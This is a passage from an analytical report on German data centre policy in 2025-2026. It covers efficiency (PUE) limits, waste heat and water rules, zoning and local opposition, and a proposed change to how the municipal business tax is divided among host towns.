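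Operators also have to report their consumption and efficiency every year for a public register, and those that serve outside customers must tell them how much energy they used. Breaking the rules can lead to a fine of up to €100,000, which is very little for a large site. If the computers on the site above use 350,000 megawatt-hours a year, lowering the PUE by 0.1 saves 35,000 megawatt-hours, worth about €4 million at 2025 prices before network charges. For a company that pays its own power bill, these savings are therefore a much stronger reason to be efficient than the fine. A colocation company that passes the bill on to its customers has less to gain, which is one argument for a legal limit.

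### How a half-empty hall raises PUE

Colocation companies object that the law regulates their PUE, which depends on their customers. Some cooling and power equipment uses the same amount of electricity whether the hall is full or not, so PUE rises when customers install few machines or run them lightly.

Take a site built for 10 megawatts of IT load. Fans, pumps, lighting and the standby losses of the power supply use a constant 0.8 megawatts. The rest of the overhead rises with the computers' consumption and adds 12% to it. The PUE is then 1.12 plus 0.8 divided by the computers' load in megawatts:

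| Power the computers use | Overhead | Total | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 2.0 MW | 12.0 MW | 1.20 |
| 5 MW | 1.4 MW | 6.4 MW | 1.28 |
| 2.5 MW | 1.1 MW | 3.6 MW | 1.44 |
| 1 MW | 0.9 MW | 1.9 MW | 1.92 |

The same building meets the PUE limit for new sites when full but not when half full. At 57% utilisation, the average calculated for German data centres in 2025, its PUE would be 1.26.

PUE can get worse when a site saves energy. If customers at the half-full site switch off idle servers that draw 1 megawatt, total consumption falls from 6.4 to about 5.3 megawatts, but the PUE rises from 1.28 to 1.32.

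But operators can reduce the effect through design. If a site has four separate halls and the operator switches on each hall's equipment only when customers move in, two full halls have a constant overhead of 0.4 megawatts and a PUE of 1.20. Partly filled halls and older buildings with one central cooling system are harder to deal with. The objection is therefore stronger for existing sites than for planned ones.

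The industry would prefer to apply the limit to the design PUE, which planners calculate before construction. That would protect operators from their customers' decisions. But the example site could then run at 1.44 for years without breaking the rule, and nobody would find out whether its cooling worked as well as planned.

### From the first draft to the cabinet bill

The government decided to loosen the Act before it wrote the data centre strategy. In November 2025 it told the Bundesrat that it would cut the Act back to what the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires and check how it worked in practice, especially for data centres. The campaign group LobbyControl takes this as a sign that the industry's arguments had already succeeded. But the coalition agreement already contained the same general aim, so lobbying in the autumn cannot be the only explanation.

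The federal government's first ministry draft of the bill is dated 1 December 2025. The strategy's March text dropped the January promise of design PUE (power usage effectiveness). On 9 April, the Economics Ministry sent a revised bill to the states and associations. According to the German Energy Agency (dena, 2026), the ministries still disagreed at that point, particularly on the efficiency and waste heat rules for data centres, and planned to bring the bill to cabinet in May. The agency called the draft as a whole a clear weakening.

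The cabinet adopted the bill on 24 June. The table compares its main clauses for data centres, apart from the later date for renewable power, with the Act of 2023:

| Subject | Act of 2023 | Cabinet bill of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Grid connection of 300 kW or more | Installed computers of 500 kW or more |
| Sites opened before July 2026 | PUE of 1.5 from July 2027, 1.3 from July 2030 | PUE of 1.6 from July 2027, 1.4 from July 2030 |
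| Newer sites | PUE of 1.2 within two years of opening | PUE of 1.2 within four years of opening |
| Reused energy at newer sites | 10%, 15% or 20%, depending on opening date | Same shares, due within four years; less is enough if the site is connected to a heat network |
| Exemptions from reuse | Three | The same three, plus one for sites with no reasonable connection to a heat network |
| Published data | Annual report for each site | Business secrets exempt; the authorities may publish other figures only in anonymous totals unless the operator agrees |
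| Information for customers | Operators must state each customer's energy use | Dropped |

The federal government's bill keeps the annual average PUE, measured in operation, rather than adopting design PUE, which relies on planners' calculations. It also gives operators more time to fill their halls, which addresses much of the colocation companies' objection. As a result, a site that opens in January 2027 would not have to prove a PUE of 1.2 until January 2031. Developers would still have to build for that value, but most of the data centres that count towards the 2030 target would not have to show by then that they had reached it.

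The looser limits for older sites have a modest effect on electricity use. Computers in German data centres used about 15 terawatt-hours in 2025, so a difference of 0.1 in PUE at every site would change electricity use by 1.5 terawatt-hours a year, or 7% of the sector's consumption. The real effect would be smaller, because the Act does not cover small server rooms and many sites already do better than the limit.

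The bill is also stricter than the EU minimum, although its stated aim is to return to that minimum. The directive requires large data centres to report and, where feasible, to reuse heat, but it sets no maximum PUE. In its April statement on the draft, Bitkom complained that German duties went far beyond EU law. In June, Bitkom (2026) welcomed the bill as a partial correction of impractical rules, but said the ministries had made the efficiency limits worse while trying to improve them.

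The government expects the whole bill, which also covers factories and other businesses, to save companies about €760 million a year in compliance costs. Public authorities' costs would rise by about €20 million a year.

Environmental groups worry more about energy use. AlgorithmWatch (2026) cites a forecast that Germany will consume 2,189 terawatt-hours of final energy in 2030 even under the existing rules, and expects the amendment to increase that. The national target is 1,867 terawatt-hours. Doubling data centre capacity would add roughly 20 terawatt-hours, so data centres account for a small part of the gap of more than 300 terawatt-hours, though their consumption is growing.

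### The bill in parliament

Tageblatt's *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (2026) reported on the day of the cabinet decision that the opposition considered the bill a step backwards. On 10 July, however, the Bundesrat welcomed the planned requirements for data centres and the construction of more of them as a contribution to Germany's digital and economic sovereignty.

In *Beschleunigte Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie*, Hausding (2026) announced a 20-minute first debate in the Bundestag for 24 September. The next day, Bitkom (2026) asked for further changes to make the rules more practical and align them with those in the rest of the EU. Before the hearing in the economics and energy committee, Oder found that environmental groups and the industry still disagreed widely.

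The final vote was expected in November, but at the end of that month the amendment was still part of the coalition's energy package. Talks on the package were continuing on 4 December.

Germany missed the 10 October 2025 deadline for putting the directive into national law. The European Commission opened proceedings against it the following month, as it did against every other member state except Czechia. When Chancellor Friedrich Merz sent the bill to the Bundesrat, he called it especially urgent because of possible financial penalties.

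Until an amendment takes effect, the stricter 2023 limits apply. An operator that opened a site in autumn 2026 has to plan for a PUE of 1.2 by autumn 2028, even though the deadline may move to 2030.

### Using the heat

Air typically leaves a server hall at around 30°C, while many German district heating networks need water at 70°C or more. A heat pump can raise the heat to that temperature, but it uses more electricity, perhaps 40,000 megawatt-hours to upgrade 100,000 megawatt-hours of server heat. This would add 0.11 to the PUE of the site described above. The cabinet bill therefore leaves electricity for upgrading waste heat out of the calculation.

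Liquid-cooled AI servers are better suited to heating because their cooling water can leave the building at 50°C or more. But the largest AI sites are most likely to be built where land is cheap and few people live. A town with 1,000 homes could use only a small part of the heat from a site that has to supply enough for 8,000. Even in a city, a heating network needs far more heat in January than in July, while the servers produce about the same amount all year.

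The law already takes account of operators that cannot find a customer. Under the Act, the quota does not apply in three cases:

- The site misses its share because of later events for which the operator is not to blame.
- A municipality or network operator has signed an agreement stating its firm intention to build or permit a heat network, and the site could meet its quota through that network within ten years.
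- The operator of a nearby network does not accept an offer of heat at cost price within six months.

The bill adds a fourth case, in which the data centre's cost-benefit analysis shows that no connection is technically and economically reasonable. The analysis must cover local heat demand and its seasonal changes. In all cases except the first, the developer must leave enough space for heat equipment so that the data centre can be connected later.

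The fourth exemption is a reasonable answer to the industry's complaint about missing networks. The clause on connected sites is harder to defend because it lets a data centre on a heat network fall below its quota and sets no lower minimum. An operator could build the pipe, deliver little heat and still comply. The bill also counts heat that an operator uses in its own offices.

Kolb (2026) wrote in *Rechenzentren boomen*, an investigation by the newsroom Correctiv, that the change would mean operators no longer necessarily have to use their waste heat. The quotas remain in the bill, but for many sites this is true in practice.

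*Abwärme Rechenzentren* (Jendrischik, 2026) reported an estimate by the research institute Fraunhofer ISI that 80 terawatt-hours of heat worth €5.8 billion would go to waste by 2045. That values the heat at about €73 per megawatt-hour. The net loss would be smaller, since supplying the heat to households would require paying for heat pumps and pipes.

Tax law is another obstacle for operators that want to give their heat away. A company that has reclaimed value added tax (VAT) on its own purchases can owe VAT on goods it gives away. In April 2024 the European Court of Justice confirmed that this applies to heat, in a case about a German biogas plant that had supplied neighbouring businesses for free. The tax is based on the cost of producing the heat, including indirect costs.

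If the tax office valued 100,000 megawatt-hours of free heat at €20 per megawatt-hour, the data centre would owe 19% VAT on €2 million, or €380,000 a year. It would owe nothing if it released the same heat into the air. If it sold the heat to a heating company, the buyer could reclaim the VAT on the invoice, so the tax would be no burden. Charging a modest price is therefore usually better for both sides than giving the heat away. Operators can meet the efficiency rules by offering heat at cost price, so they do not have to give it away.

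### The first public register

From the 319 named and 166 anonymous entries in the Economics Ministry's register of August 2026, Burtscher draws three findings, one of which comes from the Federal Environment Agency:

- A little over a third of the data centres already meet future legal limits on PUE.
- Another third of the individually listed sites have a PUE above 1.5.
- The existing sites reuse just under 3% of their energy.

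Burtscher concludes that ambitious limits are possible and that regulation is necessary. The first conclusion is evidence against the claim that the limits are out of reach. This evidence is weaker for colocation, because a company that fills a hall with its own machines can reach a low PUE more easily than an operator waiting for tenants. Testing the industry's argument would require comparing sites with similar utilisation.

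Under the Act, the third of sites with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) above 1.5 would have to improve by July 2027. The bill would give those between 1.5 and 1.6 three more years. The low figure for reused energy suggests that few operators supply heat unless they are required to or receive a good offer. It does not show whether the quotas work, because they apply only to sites opened since July 2026.

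The register is a poor sample of the whole sector, although the true response rate is higher than Burtscher's figure of a quarter. The estimate of 2,000 sites includes all data centres above 100 kilowatts, but only those of 300 kilowatts or more have to report. Operators supply the figures themselves, and Burtscher wants the authorities to check them. Companies with good results have more reason to report, so the sector as a whole may be less efficient than the register suggests. Percentages of sites also don't measure capacity, because a small server centre counts as much as a campus in Frankfurt.

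The bill could make the next edition less informative. Operators would still have to report, and their customers would have to supply data for this, but the authorities would have to keep the reports confidential, though they could share them for research. The federal export office BAFA, which also oversees energy rules, would spot-check whether companies report and have energy management systems. The clause on these checks does not mention PUE or waste heat.

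### Water

Many data centres cool themselves by evaporating water. Each litre evaporated removes about 0.7 kilowatt-hours of heat, so this method needs much less electricity than a refrigeration machine. It lowers the PUE but uses up drinking water or groundwater, mostly on hot days, when other demand for water is also high. A strict PUE limit without a water limit can therefore push operators towards evaporative cooling. The bill's efficiency clause does not limit water use. Supplying heat to a heating network avoids the conflict, because that heat no longer has to be removed by evaporation.

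Kolb's team at Correctiv used the register to compare the locations of the 319 named data centres with the regions where authorities had asked people to save water or restricted its use in summer 2026. They found 109 of the sites, about a third, in 22 such regions.

| City | Named sites | Reported water use |
|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart | 13 | About 25 million litres a year at three sites combined |
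| Munich | 16 | About 100 million litres in 2025 at one data centre of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences |

For comparison, Kolb reports that a brewery in Flensburg, Schleswig-Holstein, may take 60 million litres a year, and the dairy company Deutsches Milchkontor, in the same state, may take 80 million. The three Stuttgart sites together use less than either permit allows, while the academy's data centre uses more than both. That data centre belongs to a public research institution, so high water use is not limited to commercial AI.

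The investigation shows that many data centres are in places where water can run short, but not that they cause the shortages. Stuttgart and Munich have many data centres because they have many people and companies. Finding a third of data centres in such regions would be remarkable only if the regions had a clearly smaller share of the country's population and business. A data centre's location also does not show how much water it uses, as some cooling systems circulate the same water for years. Correctiv had no consumption figure to report for ten of the 13 Stuttgart sites.

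The gaps in the register affect this comparison too. Equinix, a large American colocation company, is extending its MU4 data centre in Aschheim near Munich, but Correctiv did not find that site in the published list. If the bill becomes law in its June form, journalists and residents may lose access to figures for some sites now on the list. Water has also become an issue in local protests against new data centres.

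### A European label

The strategy's other efficiency measure is to press for an EU label and minimum standards. Work on a label has begun. According to Burtscher, it would rate energy efficiency from A to G, like the labels on fridges and washing machines, and show information about water use. Customers could then compare colocation sites in Frankfurt and Amsterdam, for example, without having to understand two national reporting systems.

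The label would be voluntary. Operators expecting an F would have no reason to apply, so buyers would mostly see good ratings. Buyers might treat a missing label as a bad sign, but only once enough sites had labels. The rating would also need to account for partly filled data centres, because a measured PUE would give a new building a poor grade in its first years and a better one as it fills, without any change to its equipment.

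In a September motion, described in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Grüne verlangen Umsetzung der EU-Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), the Greens called for grid operators to give preference to especially efficient and sustainable data centres when allocating connections. This preference would help a developer facing a wait into the 2030s far more than a good grade would. But a site applying for a connection has no operating record, so grid operators would have to rank it by its design PUE and check years later whether it achieved that figure.

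## Land, building permits and local opposition

A developer with a promised grid connection still needs land where the law allows a large data centre. In most cases a town council first has to adopt a new plan for the site, and several projects in Hesse have stalled or failed at that stage.

### The promise of preferred areas

The German government designated no land for data centres in its strategy. It promised a plan for preferred areas, which it wants to develop with grid operators, states, municipalities and business development agencies. Data centres in these areas would benefit from special rules, but the government did not say what those rules would be.

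The government is focusing on former power stations, mines and factories. These sites usually have some of the roads, pipes and cables a data centre needs, and building on them uses up less open countryside. The government is looking for sites that are ready for use and face no foreseeable competition, for example for the grid connection. The second condition could rule out many old power stations, because battery developers want the same connections.

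The government also promised a catalogue of criteria to help municipalities assess and rank sites. It wants to evaluate existing local policies with the states and municipalities, then draw up the criteria, then write guidance that builds on earlier work in states such as Hesse. This could help councils with no experience of the industry. Only 1.4% of Germany's data centres are in very rural areas with weak economies, which would be about 28 out of 2,000.

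In the 2025 consultation, the municipal utilities' association VKU had asked for more definite measures, namely priority zones near substations and heating networks, and permits in less than 12 months (VKU, 2025).

### Who can designate a site

German planning law works on three levels (state, region and municipality) and has no rules specifically for data centres, as Slaughter and May point out. The federal parliament writes the framework, but the federal government has almost no power to zone individual plots.

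| Who | Instrument | What it can do for a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Bundestag | Federal Building Code | Allow data centres outside built-up areas without a zoning plan |
| State or regional planning body | State or regional plan | Reserve an area, which municipalities then have to respect in their own plans |
| Municipality | Land-use plan for its whole territory | Mark the area for commercial, industrial or special use |
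| Municipality | Zoning plan for the site (*Bebauungsplan*) | Set binding rules on use, building height and building lines |

A federal list of preferred areas would have no legal force until a state, region or municipality wrote it into a plan, or the Bundestag changed the Building Code.

In mid-July 2026, four months after the cabinet's decision, the government and its partners still had to develop the concept, according to *Nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie: Was sich rechtlich ändert – und was nicht* by Hog and Frieser (2026), lawyers at GÖRG. They doubt that municipalities can provide enough land. Designating land requires local acceptance, a basis in regional planning and coordinated infrastructure planning, which they found much of Germany does not have yet. Until these are in place, developers have to negotiate site by site.

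### An old power station in Lübbenau

The government's model for reusing land is a site in Lübbenau, a town in the Lusatian lignite district of Brandenburg, where a lignite power station operated until 1996. Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of the retail group that owns Lidl, began building a data centre there in November 2025. It announced an investment of €11 billion and an initial connection of about 200 megawatts.

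The main attraction was electricity. heise online reported that the old site has the power connection the project needs. Wildberger said he had in mind land such as old power stations and large former factories. Lusatia and the Rhenish mining area already have high-voltage lines, and few others want the land there. On a smaller scale, Deutsche Telekom put the machines for its AI cloud into a former bank vault in Munich.

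Lübbenau also did well in a rating for the environmental group Greenpeace, a critic of the expansion. *Rechenzentren im Greenpeace-Check* (Kuhn and Vargas, 2026) scored 33 German projects of more than 100 megawatts from 1 (best) to 5, and Lübbenau came first with 2.2.

Few old industrial sites are as ready for use. Hog and Frieser warn buyers to check for contaminated soil, other people's rights to use the land, and listed buildings. Cleaning up a former factory can take longer than preparing a field, and the buyer may not know the cost until the work has begun.

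Wildlife can move into disused sites, and species protection law also applies there, so giving a site preferred status would not remove the need to protect animals before construction. One of Europe's largest data centres is to be built on a former US barracks near Nierstein, in Rhineland-Palatinate. Workers first have to relocate lizards and put up nest boxes for birds, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nistkästen und Schuttzäune* (2026).

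### From a plot to a permit

If a zoning plan already covers the plot, the developer must check whether it allows a data centre. German zoning distinguishes between commercial areas, where businesses must not disturb their neighbours much, and industrial areas, which allow more disturbance. Whether a data centre needs a commercial or an industrial area depends on its noise and exhaust.

Where there is no zoning plan, a new building inside a town has to fit in with its surroundings, which a large data centre rarely does. Permission is very hard to get outside built-up areas, because data centres lack the privileged status that allows wind turbines and large batteries to be built there without a zoning plan.

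Many developers and municipalities avoid these difficulties by creating a special area with rules written for a data centre. That requires a new zoning plan. For a large site, the full procedure then looks roughly like this:

1. The municipality checks its land-use plan. If this shows farmland on the site, the council has to change it too, because a zoning plan must follow from the land-use plan.
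2. The council decides to draw up a zoning plan. Experts prepare reports on matters such as noise, traffic and wildlife.
3. The municipality publishes the draft. Residents and public authorities comment on it, and the council weighs their objections.
4. The council votes on the final plan, which takes effect on publication.
5. The developer applies to the local building authority for a building permit, which takes up to about six months.
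6. The developer applies for an emissions permit for the backup generators, which takes about seven months and involves the public again.
7. Depending on the design, the site needs further permits, for example for a substation or for cooling water.

The 50-megawatt threshold for the emissions permit applies to the generators' thermal input, the energy in their fuel. A diesel generator turns roughly 40% of this into electricity, so the threshold corresponds to about 20 megawatts of backup power. To keep running through a power cut, a site with a 100-megawatt connection needs generators with a thermal input of about 250 megawatts, five times the threshold.

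The emissions permit replaces most other permits for the generators, but not the building permit for the data centre itself. It can matter more for zoning, because lawyers treat the need for such a permit as a strong sign that a project belongs in an industrial area. But the generators normally run only for tests and in emergencies, and the courts have not settled how to classify a data centre with many of them. A neighbour could therefore sue over the choice of zone, which is one more reason to create a special area.

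### Where the time goes

A developer who meets all the legal conditions has a right to a building permit, but nobody has a right to a zoning plan, because adopting one is a political decision. The industry association Bitkom identified this as the system's weak point in *Digitalisierung beschleunigen* (2026), its April statement on the planned reform of the Building Code. Part-time council members decide on projects that matter to the whole country, and can reject one without finding any legal fault in it.

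Bitkom wants a faster zoning procedure that ideally takes no more than a year. If the developer then applied for the building and emissions permits together, the process would take about 19 months. A project that began in January 2027 would have its permits in August 2028, leaving a little over two years to build before the end of 2030. If the zoning plan took two years, about 16 months would be left to build.

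Bitkom cites an estimate by the industry federation BDI that German planning and permit procedures take six months longer on average than the law provides for.

Bavaria's experience suggests that permits are not usually the main obstacle. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, the state's economics ministry told members of the Bavarian parliament in 2026 that a data centre could be ready in about six months under favourable conditions, or take several years if the energy infrastructure needed expanding first. The ministry regularly sees the grid connection as the bottleneck. It plans no changes to the state building code to speed up standardised or modular data centres.

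Most projects in Bavaria are also still at an early stage. A contact point that the state opened in October 2025 had registered about 115 enquiries and plans, of which about 15 counted as concrete projects. The zoning plan matters most for the few projects that already have a promised power connection, because most of the others will come too late for 2030 anyway. A council that refuses a zoning plan is therefore likely to block a project that the government needs to meet its target.

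### The practice check

The government's main answer to slow procedures is a "practice check". Officials review the existing rules with data centre operators, look for ways to apply them faster, and note where changing the law would help. The check covers zoning law, building permits, the emissions rules for backup generators and the use of digital procedures. The government also promised a regular exchange with states and municipalities about methods that have worked.

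The check was still under way in mid-July 2026, according to the lawyers Hog and Frieser. They expect it to have a limited effect unless new laws follow, because it can identify improvements but cannot change binding rules. The government wants to speed up procedures while keeping environmental standards, but the lawyers think procedures on emissions, nature and species protection will be hard to shorten for sites that cover a lot of land.

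The check is better suited to permits than to zoning. If one authority takes four months to process an application and another takes eight, the slower one can learn from the faster. Comparing authorities doesn't help with zoning when the council does not want the developer's project.

### Refusals around Frankfurt

The clearest case of local opposition is Groß-Gerau, a town south-west of Frankfurt. Earlier in 2026, its council voted against a planned €2.5 billion data centre after extensive local protests (Stenlund, *Tyskland planerar att bygga dubbelt så många datacenter*, Realtid, 2026). The project's value is about three quarters of what investors put into data centre buildings and their technical equipment across Germany in 2025.

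Critics raise concerns about electricity, water and waste heat, and also ask whether a town gets enough in return for the strain on its infrastructure. In Dietzenbach, south of Frankfurt, Google is building a large site, and EdgeConneX and Maincubes also have plans there. The town of about 35,000 people expects around 100 skilled jobs from Google's site. It also hopes for more tax revenue, but the amount is uncertain.

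In April, Bitkom said that projects in three Hessian towns besides Groß-Gerau (Maintal, Babenhausen and Hattersheim) had in recent months faced long delays, been politically reconsidered or come to a halt during the zoning procedure.

The planned site in Maintal, just east of Frankfurt, shows how the grid shortage can add to local objections. EdgeConneX planned a data centre of more than 100 megawatts that would start operating before a grid connection was available, so it would have to generate power on site. A town that might have accepted a data centre alone then also has to decide on a power plant. Kuhn and Vargas put the project last in their ranking.

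They rated six of the 33 projects unacceptable, four of them in Hesse. They considered another 16 so seriously flawed that planning should stop until the developers had reworked them, and said nine should continue only under conditions. Besides Lübbenau, they rated only one project acceptable, in Nauen, west of Berlin.

The ranking combines 12 indicators. Environmental effects make up half of the score, with emphasis on renewable power and water use in dry regions. Social effects, company conduct and political effects share the other half equally. Greenpeace chose the indicators and weights itself, so an organisation that gave more weight to jobs or digital independence could produce a different ranking.

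Kuhn and Vargas write that a single site of this size can use as much electricity as a city with around 300,000 households. That is the consumption of a 100-megawatt site running at full power all year. But at the German average utilisation of 57%, the site would use as much as about 170,000 households, which is still several times the number of homes in Dietzenbach.

Other councils have said yes to data centres. In August 2026, Gießen, a university city north of Frankfurt, cleared the way for its first. ntv's *Erstes Rechenzentrum Gießens darf gebaut werden* (2026) put the area at six hectares, including a new business park in the west of the city. A data centre is easier to defend in a council meeting when the site also has space for other employers.

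### Proposals to limit the council's role

The data centre industry wants the Bundestag to change building law, and the Housing Ministry's draft reform of the Building Code, dated 1 April 2026, gave it an opportunity to lobby for this. Within weeks, the American company Vantage Data Centers registered as lobbying for rules suited to data centres, according to the Lobbyregister's *BauGB-Novelle* (2026). Greenpeace rated the company's project in Bad Vilbel unacceptable.

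Under Bitkom's mildest proposal, the developer would draft the zoning plan, and the council could still approve it, ask for changes or reject it. After the public consultation, the municipality would have six months to put an approved plan into force. The developer could apply for the other permits as soon as the council had approved the draft, and receive them on condition that the plan took effect. This could save up to seven months in towns that want the project. The risk is that a council relies on expert reports that the developer commissioned.

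A second proposal goes much further and would give some data centres the privileged status that batteries already have. A council could then no longer stop a project outside the built-up area simply by refusing to adopt a plan. The authorities would still examine the effects on nature, noise and flooding, and the municipality would take part in the procedure.

Bitkom describes this exemption as narrow. A site would need to have a technical reason for its location, matter beyond its local area, and count as critical infrastructure. But Bitkom also wants an exemption for data centres that depend on being close to power, telecommunications or heating networks. The operator of almost any large data centre could argue this, since they all need a strong grid connection.

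Bitkom compares local resistance to data centres with the early years of wind power, when many towns opposed turbines despite national support. The comparison is fair but gives little reason for optimism, because local opposition to wind turbines has continued even though they have had privileged status since 1997.

In August, Bitkom's *Rechenzentren schneller bauen. Digitale Souveränität stärken* (2026) added a third idea. Until the end of 2030, the law would declare the construction of data centres that count as critical infrastructure (from 3.5 megawatts), along with their grid connections and backup generators, to be in the "overriding public interest". Telecommunications networks already have this status. The status gives a project more weight against concerns such as nature conservation, and can make an authority's decision easier to justify.

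The threshold is low, and the largest new sites exceed it many times over. The proposal could help a project such as Nierstein, which includes species protection work. In Groß-Gerau, the developer would still have needed the council to adopt a plan.

The federal government has chosen to try a financial incentive first. It wants host towns to receive more of the tax that data centres pay, a plan that *Kommunen sollen an Steuern von Rechenzentren verdienen* (2026) linked to growing local resistance. Councils would keep their power to decide under this plan, whereas privileged status for data centres would take much of it away.

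### What people tell pollsters

On 2 September 2026, Bitkom published a survey under a headline about a majority open to data centres on their own doorstep. Bitkom Research, the association's own polling company, interviewed 1,006 people aged 16 and over by telephone between early July and early August. The results, from Bitkom's *Trotz Kritik am Energieverbrauch* (2026), look favourable to the industry in most respects:

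| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Positive about a new data centre in their own town | 66% |
| Of all respondents, very positive | 40% |
| Rather or very negative about one in their own town | 25% |
| Germany needs more data centres | 73% |
| Data centres use too much energy | 88% |
| Someone should explain better what new data centres are for | 92% |

A random sample of this size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance does not explain the majority. At least 54% of respondents must have both welcomed a data centre in their town and said that data centres use too much energy. Many people apparently think operators should correct the energy use but do not consider it a reason to refuse a site.

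The wording of Bitkom's survey is the bigger problem. Interviewers asked people to imagine a new data centre in their town and say how they would feel about it in general, without giving its size, location, water use or number of generators. Respondents could have pictured a modest office building or a campus with its own gas plant, and 17% did not have even a rough idea of what a data centre is. An independent poll that described a specific project would be a better test of support, since Bitkom represents companies that build and run data centres.

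Even a perfect national survey would be a poor guide to how a local council will vote. Most respondents live in places where nobody plans a large data centre, so they can agree without expecting to live near one. Residents of Maintal or Groß-Gerau have maps and noise reports for a specific plot, and some of them live next to it. Around Frankfurt, people may also be judging the fifth or tenth data centre in the area, while the survey question was about one. Bitkom itself notes that some municipalities resist particular projects despite broad approval nationally.

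Opponents also have more reason to act. The benefits of a data centre go to users all over the country, while the noise, traffic and loss of open land affect one neighbourhood. If a quarter of the people in a town the size of Dietzenbach opposed a project, that would be almost 9,000 residents. A few hundred can fill a council meeting, and council members face these voters again at the next local election.

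## Sharing the municipal business tax with host towns

A council that approves a data centre often gains very little tax revenue from it. German law divides a company's municipal business tax among towns according to the wages it pays in each, and data centres employ few people. In September 2026 the federal cabinet adopted a bill that would make electrical capacity count for nine times as much as wages. In early December the government was still describing the change as a plan.

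### How the tax works

The municipal business tax, the *Gewerbesteuer*, is calculated in three steps:

1. The tax office works out the company's taxable business profit. This is roughly its ordinary profit plus certain items, such as part of its interest payments.
2. The tax office multiplies the profit by a federal base rate of 3.5%. The result is the base amount.
3. The municipality multiplies the base amount by its own multiplier, a percentage that the council sets.

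A company with €100 million of taxable profit has a base amount of €3.5 million. At a multiplier of 400%, it pays €14 million, or 14% of its profit.

If the company has sites in several municipalities, the tax office divides the base amount among them before the third step. Each municipality then applies its multiplier to its own part. Normally a town's part depends on its share of the wages the company pays in Germany. The Bundestag research service's *Gewerbesteuerliche Anreize für Gemeinden zur Ansiedlung von Rechenzentren* (2024) explains that the tax is meant to compensate towns for the burdens a business causes, so it does not matter which site earns the profit.

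Wages are a reasonable measure of the burden on a host town when a business mainly brings people, who need roads, schools and housing, but a data centre mostly brings buildings, cables, cooling equipment and generators.

Suppose the company in the example has its head office in a large city and a data centre in a small town, where it pays 1% of its wages. The town gets 1% of the base amount (€35,000) and collects €140,000 at a multiplier of 400%. With the same multiplier, the city collects €13.86 million. A share of 1% is realistic for a large employer. The 100 or so jobs that Dietzenbach expects from Google's site would be 1% of the workforce of a company with 10,000 employees in Germany.

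The problem arises only when a company has sites in more than one municipality. If a developer sets up a separate company for one data centre and runs that company entirely from the host town, the town already receives all the tax on its profit.

### Exceptions in existing law

Wind farms raised the same problem two decades ago. In 2007 the Federal Fiscal Court ruled that a wind farm's effects on the landscape, house prices and tourism did not justify a different division of the tax. The Bundestag responded with a special rule for wind power from 2009. It later extended the rule to solar power and, from 2025, added one for energy storage. For companies that only run such plants, the tax is now divided 10% by wages and 90% by installed capacity.

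Towns with data centres can use two general provisions, but neither helps much. The first is a hardship clause for cases where the normal rule is obviously unfair, but the courts interpret it narrowly. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, a town does not qualify just because a site uses a lot of land or pays no wages. High energy use has apparently not been enough either, and legal commentators point out that a town can use a data centre's waste heat in return.

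The second provision lets the company and all the municipalities concerned agree on a different split, even after the tax is due, and the agreement binds the tax office. But the head-office city has to agree, and in the example it would give up part of €13.86 million and get nothing in return.

### From a promise to a bill

In March the government promised only to examine a special rule for data centres. On 2 July the coalition parties decided to introduce one as part of a wider programme for growth and jobs, according to eco's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Bundesministeriums der Finanzen für ein Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes 2027* (2026). The public debate was about another part of the deal, an income tax cut that the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Koalition einigt sich auf Steuerentlastungen* put at about €10 billion a year.

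The Finance Ministry combined the two in a draft law on 18 August and gave associations three working days to comment. The cabinet adopted the bill on 2 September, as *Kabinett beschließt Einkommensteuerreform* (2026) reported. Chancellor Merz sent it to the Bundesrat two days later as paper 507/26, marked especially urgent because the new income tax rates are supposed to apply from January 2027.

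The Bundestag scheduled its first debate on the bill for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Erste Lesung des Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes*). At the end of that month, Leersch (2026) reported in *Bundesrat verlangt Änderungen bei Zuschlagsbesteuerung* that the Bundesrat wanted changes to the bill, above all to the taxation of pay supplements. The bill needs the Bundesrat's consent to become law.

There was no public sign of a final vote by early December. On 2 December Thomas Jarzombek, a CDU politician and parliamentary state secretary in the Digital Ministry, promised at an AI conference in Potsdam that host municipalities would receive a direct share of the tax, according to *Kommunen sollen an Steuern von Rechenzentren verdienen*.

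The Deutscher Landkreistag and the Deutscher Städte- und Gemeindebund, which represent counties and smaller towns, had asked for the rule in a different bill, the annual tax act. In their *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes 2027* (2026), they said they could not understand why the ministry had left it out of that act. The Bundestag was due to vote on the act on 12 November, according to Leersch's *Entscheidung über Jahressteuergesetz 2026 und Änderung der Abgabenordnung* (2026). The data centre rule is instead part of the income tax bill, so it depends on a compromise about top tax rates, child benefit and Sunday pay.

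### What the bill would change

The German government's *Entwurf eines Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes 2027* (2026) covers businesses that exclusively operate data centres. The tax office would divide one tenth of their base amount according to wages and nine tenths according to non-redundant rated electrical connection capacity ("nicht redundante elektrische Nennanschlussleistung").

Data centres often have a second grid connection in case the first one fails. "Non-redundant" means that the spare connection does not count. The figure used is the maximum capacity agreed in the operator's contract with the grid operator or energy supplier, whether or not the site draws that much. A town's share would be:

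0.1 × (wages paid in the town ÷ all wages) + 0.9 × (connection capacity in the town ÷ all connection capacity)

In the example, the town has the company's only data centre. Leaving aside the small connection of the head office, the town's share would be 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 100%, or 90.1%. With both multipliers at 400%, the revenue would change as follows:

| | Under the wage rule | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
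| Town with the data centre | €140,000 | €12.6 million |
| City with the head office | €13.86 million | €1.4 million |
| Total | €14 million | €14 million |

The town would keep only part of the €12.6 million. Municipalities pass on 35% of the base amount to the federal and state governments, here about €1.1 million. Most states also reduce their grants to towns whose tax revenue rises, and many towns pay part of their income to their county.

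The rule would apply from the 2027 tax year to all data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity. The government says it would make municipalities more willing to provide land, and Jarzombek spoke of towns with new data centres. But the clause covers existing sites as well as new ones, so it would also shift revenue to towns that approved their data centres years ago and don't need the incentive.

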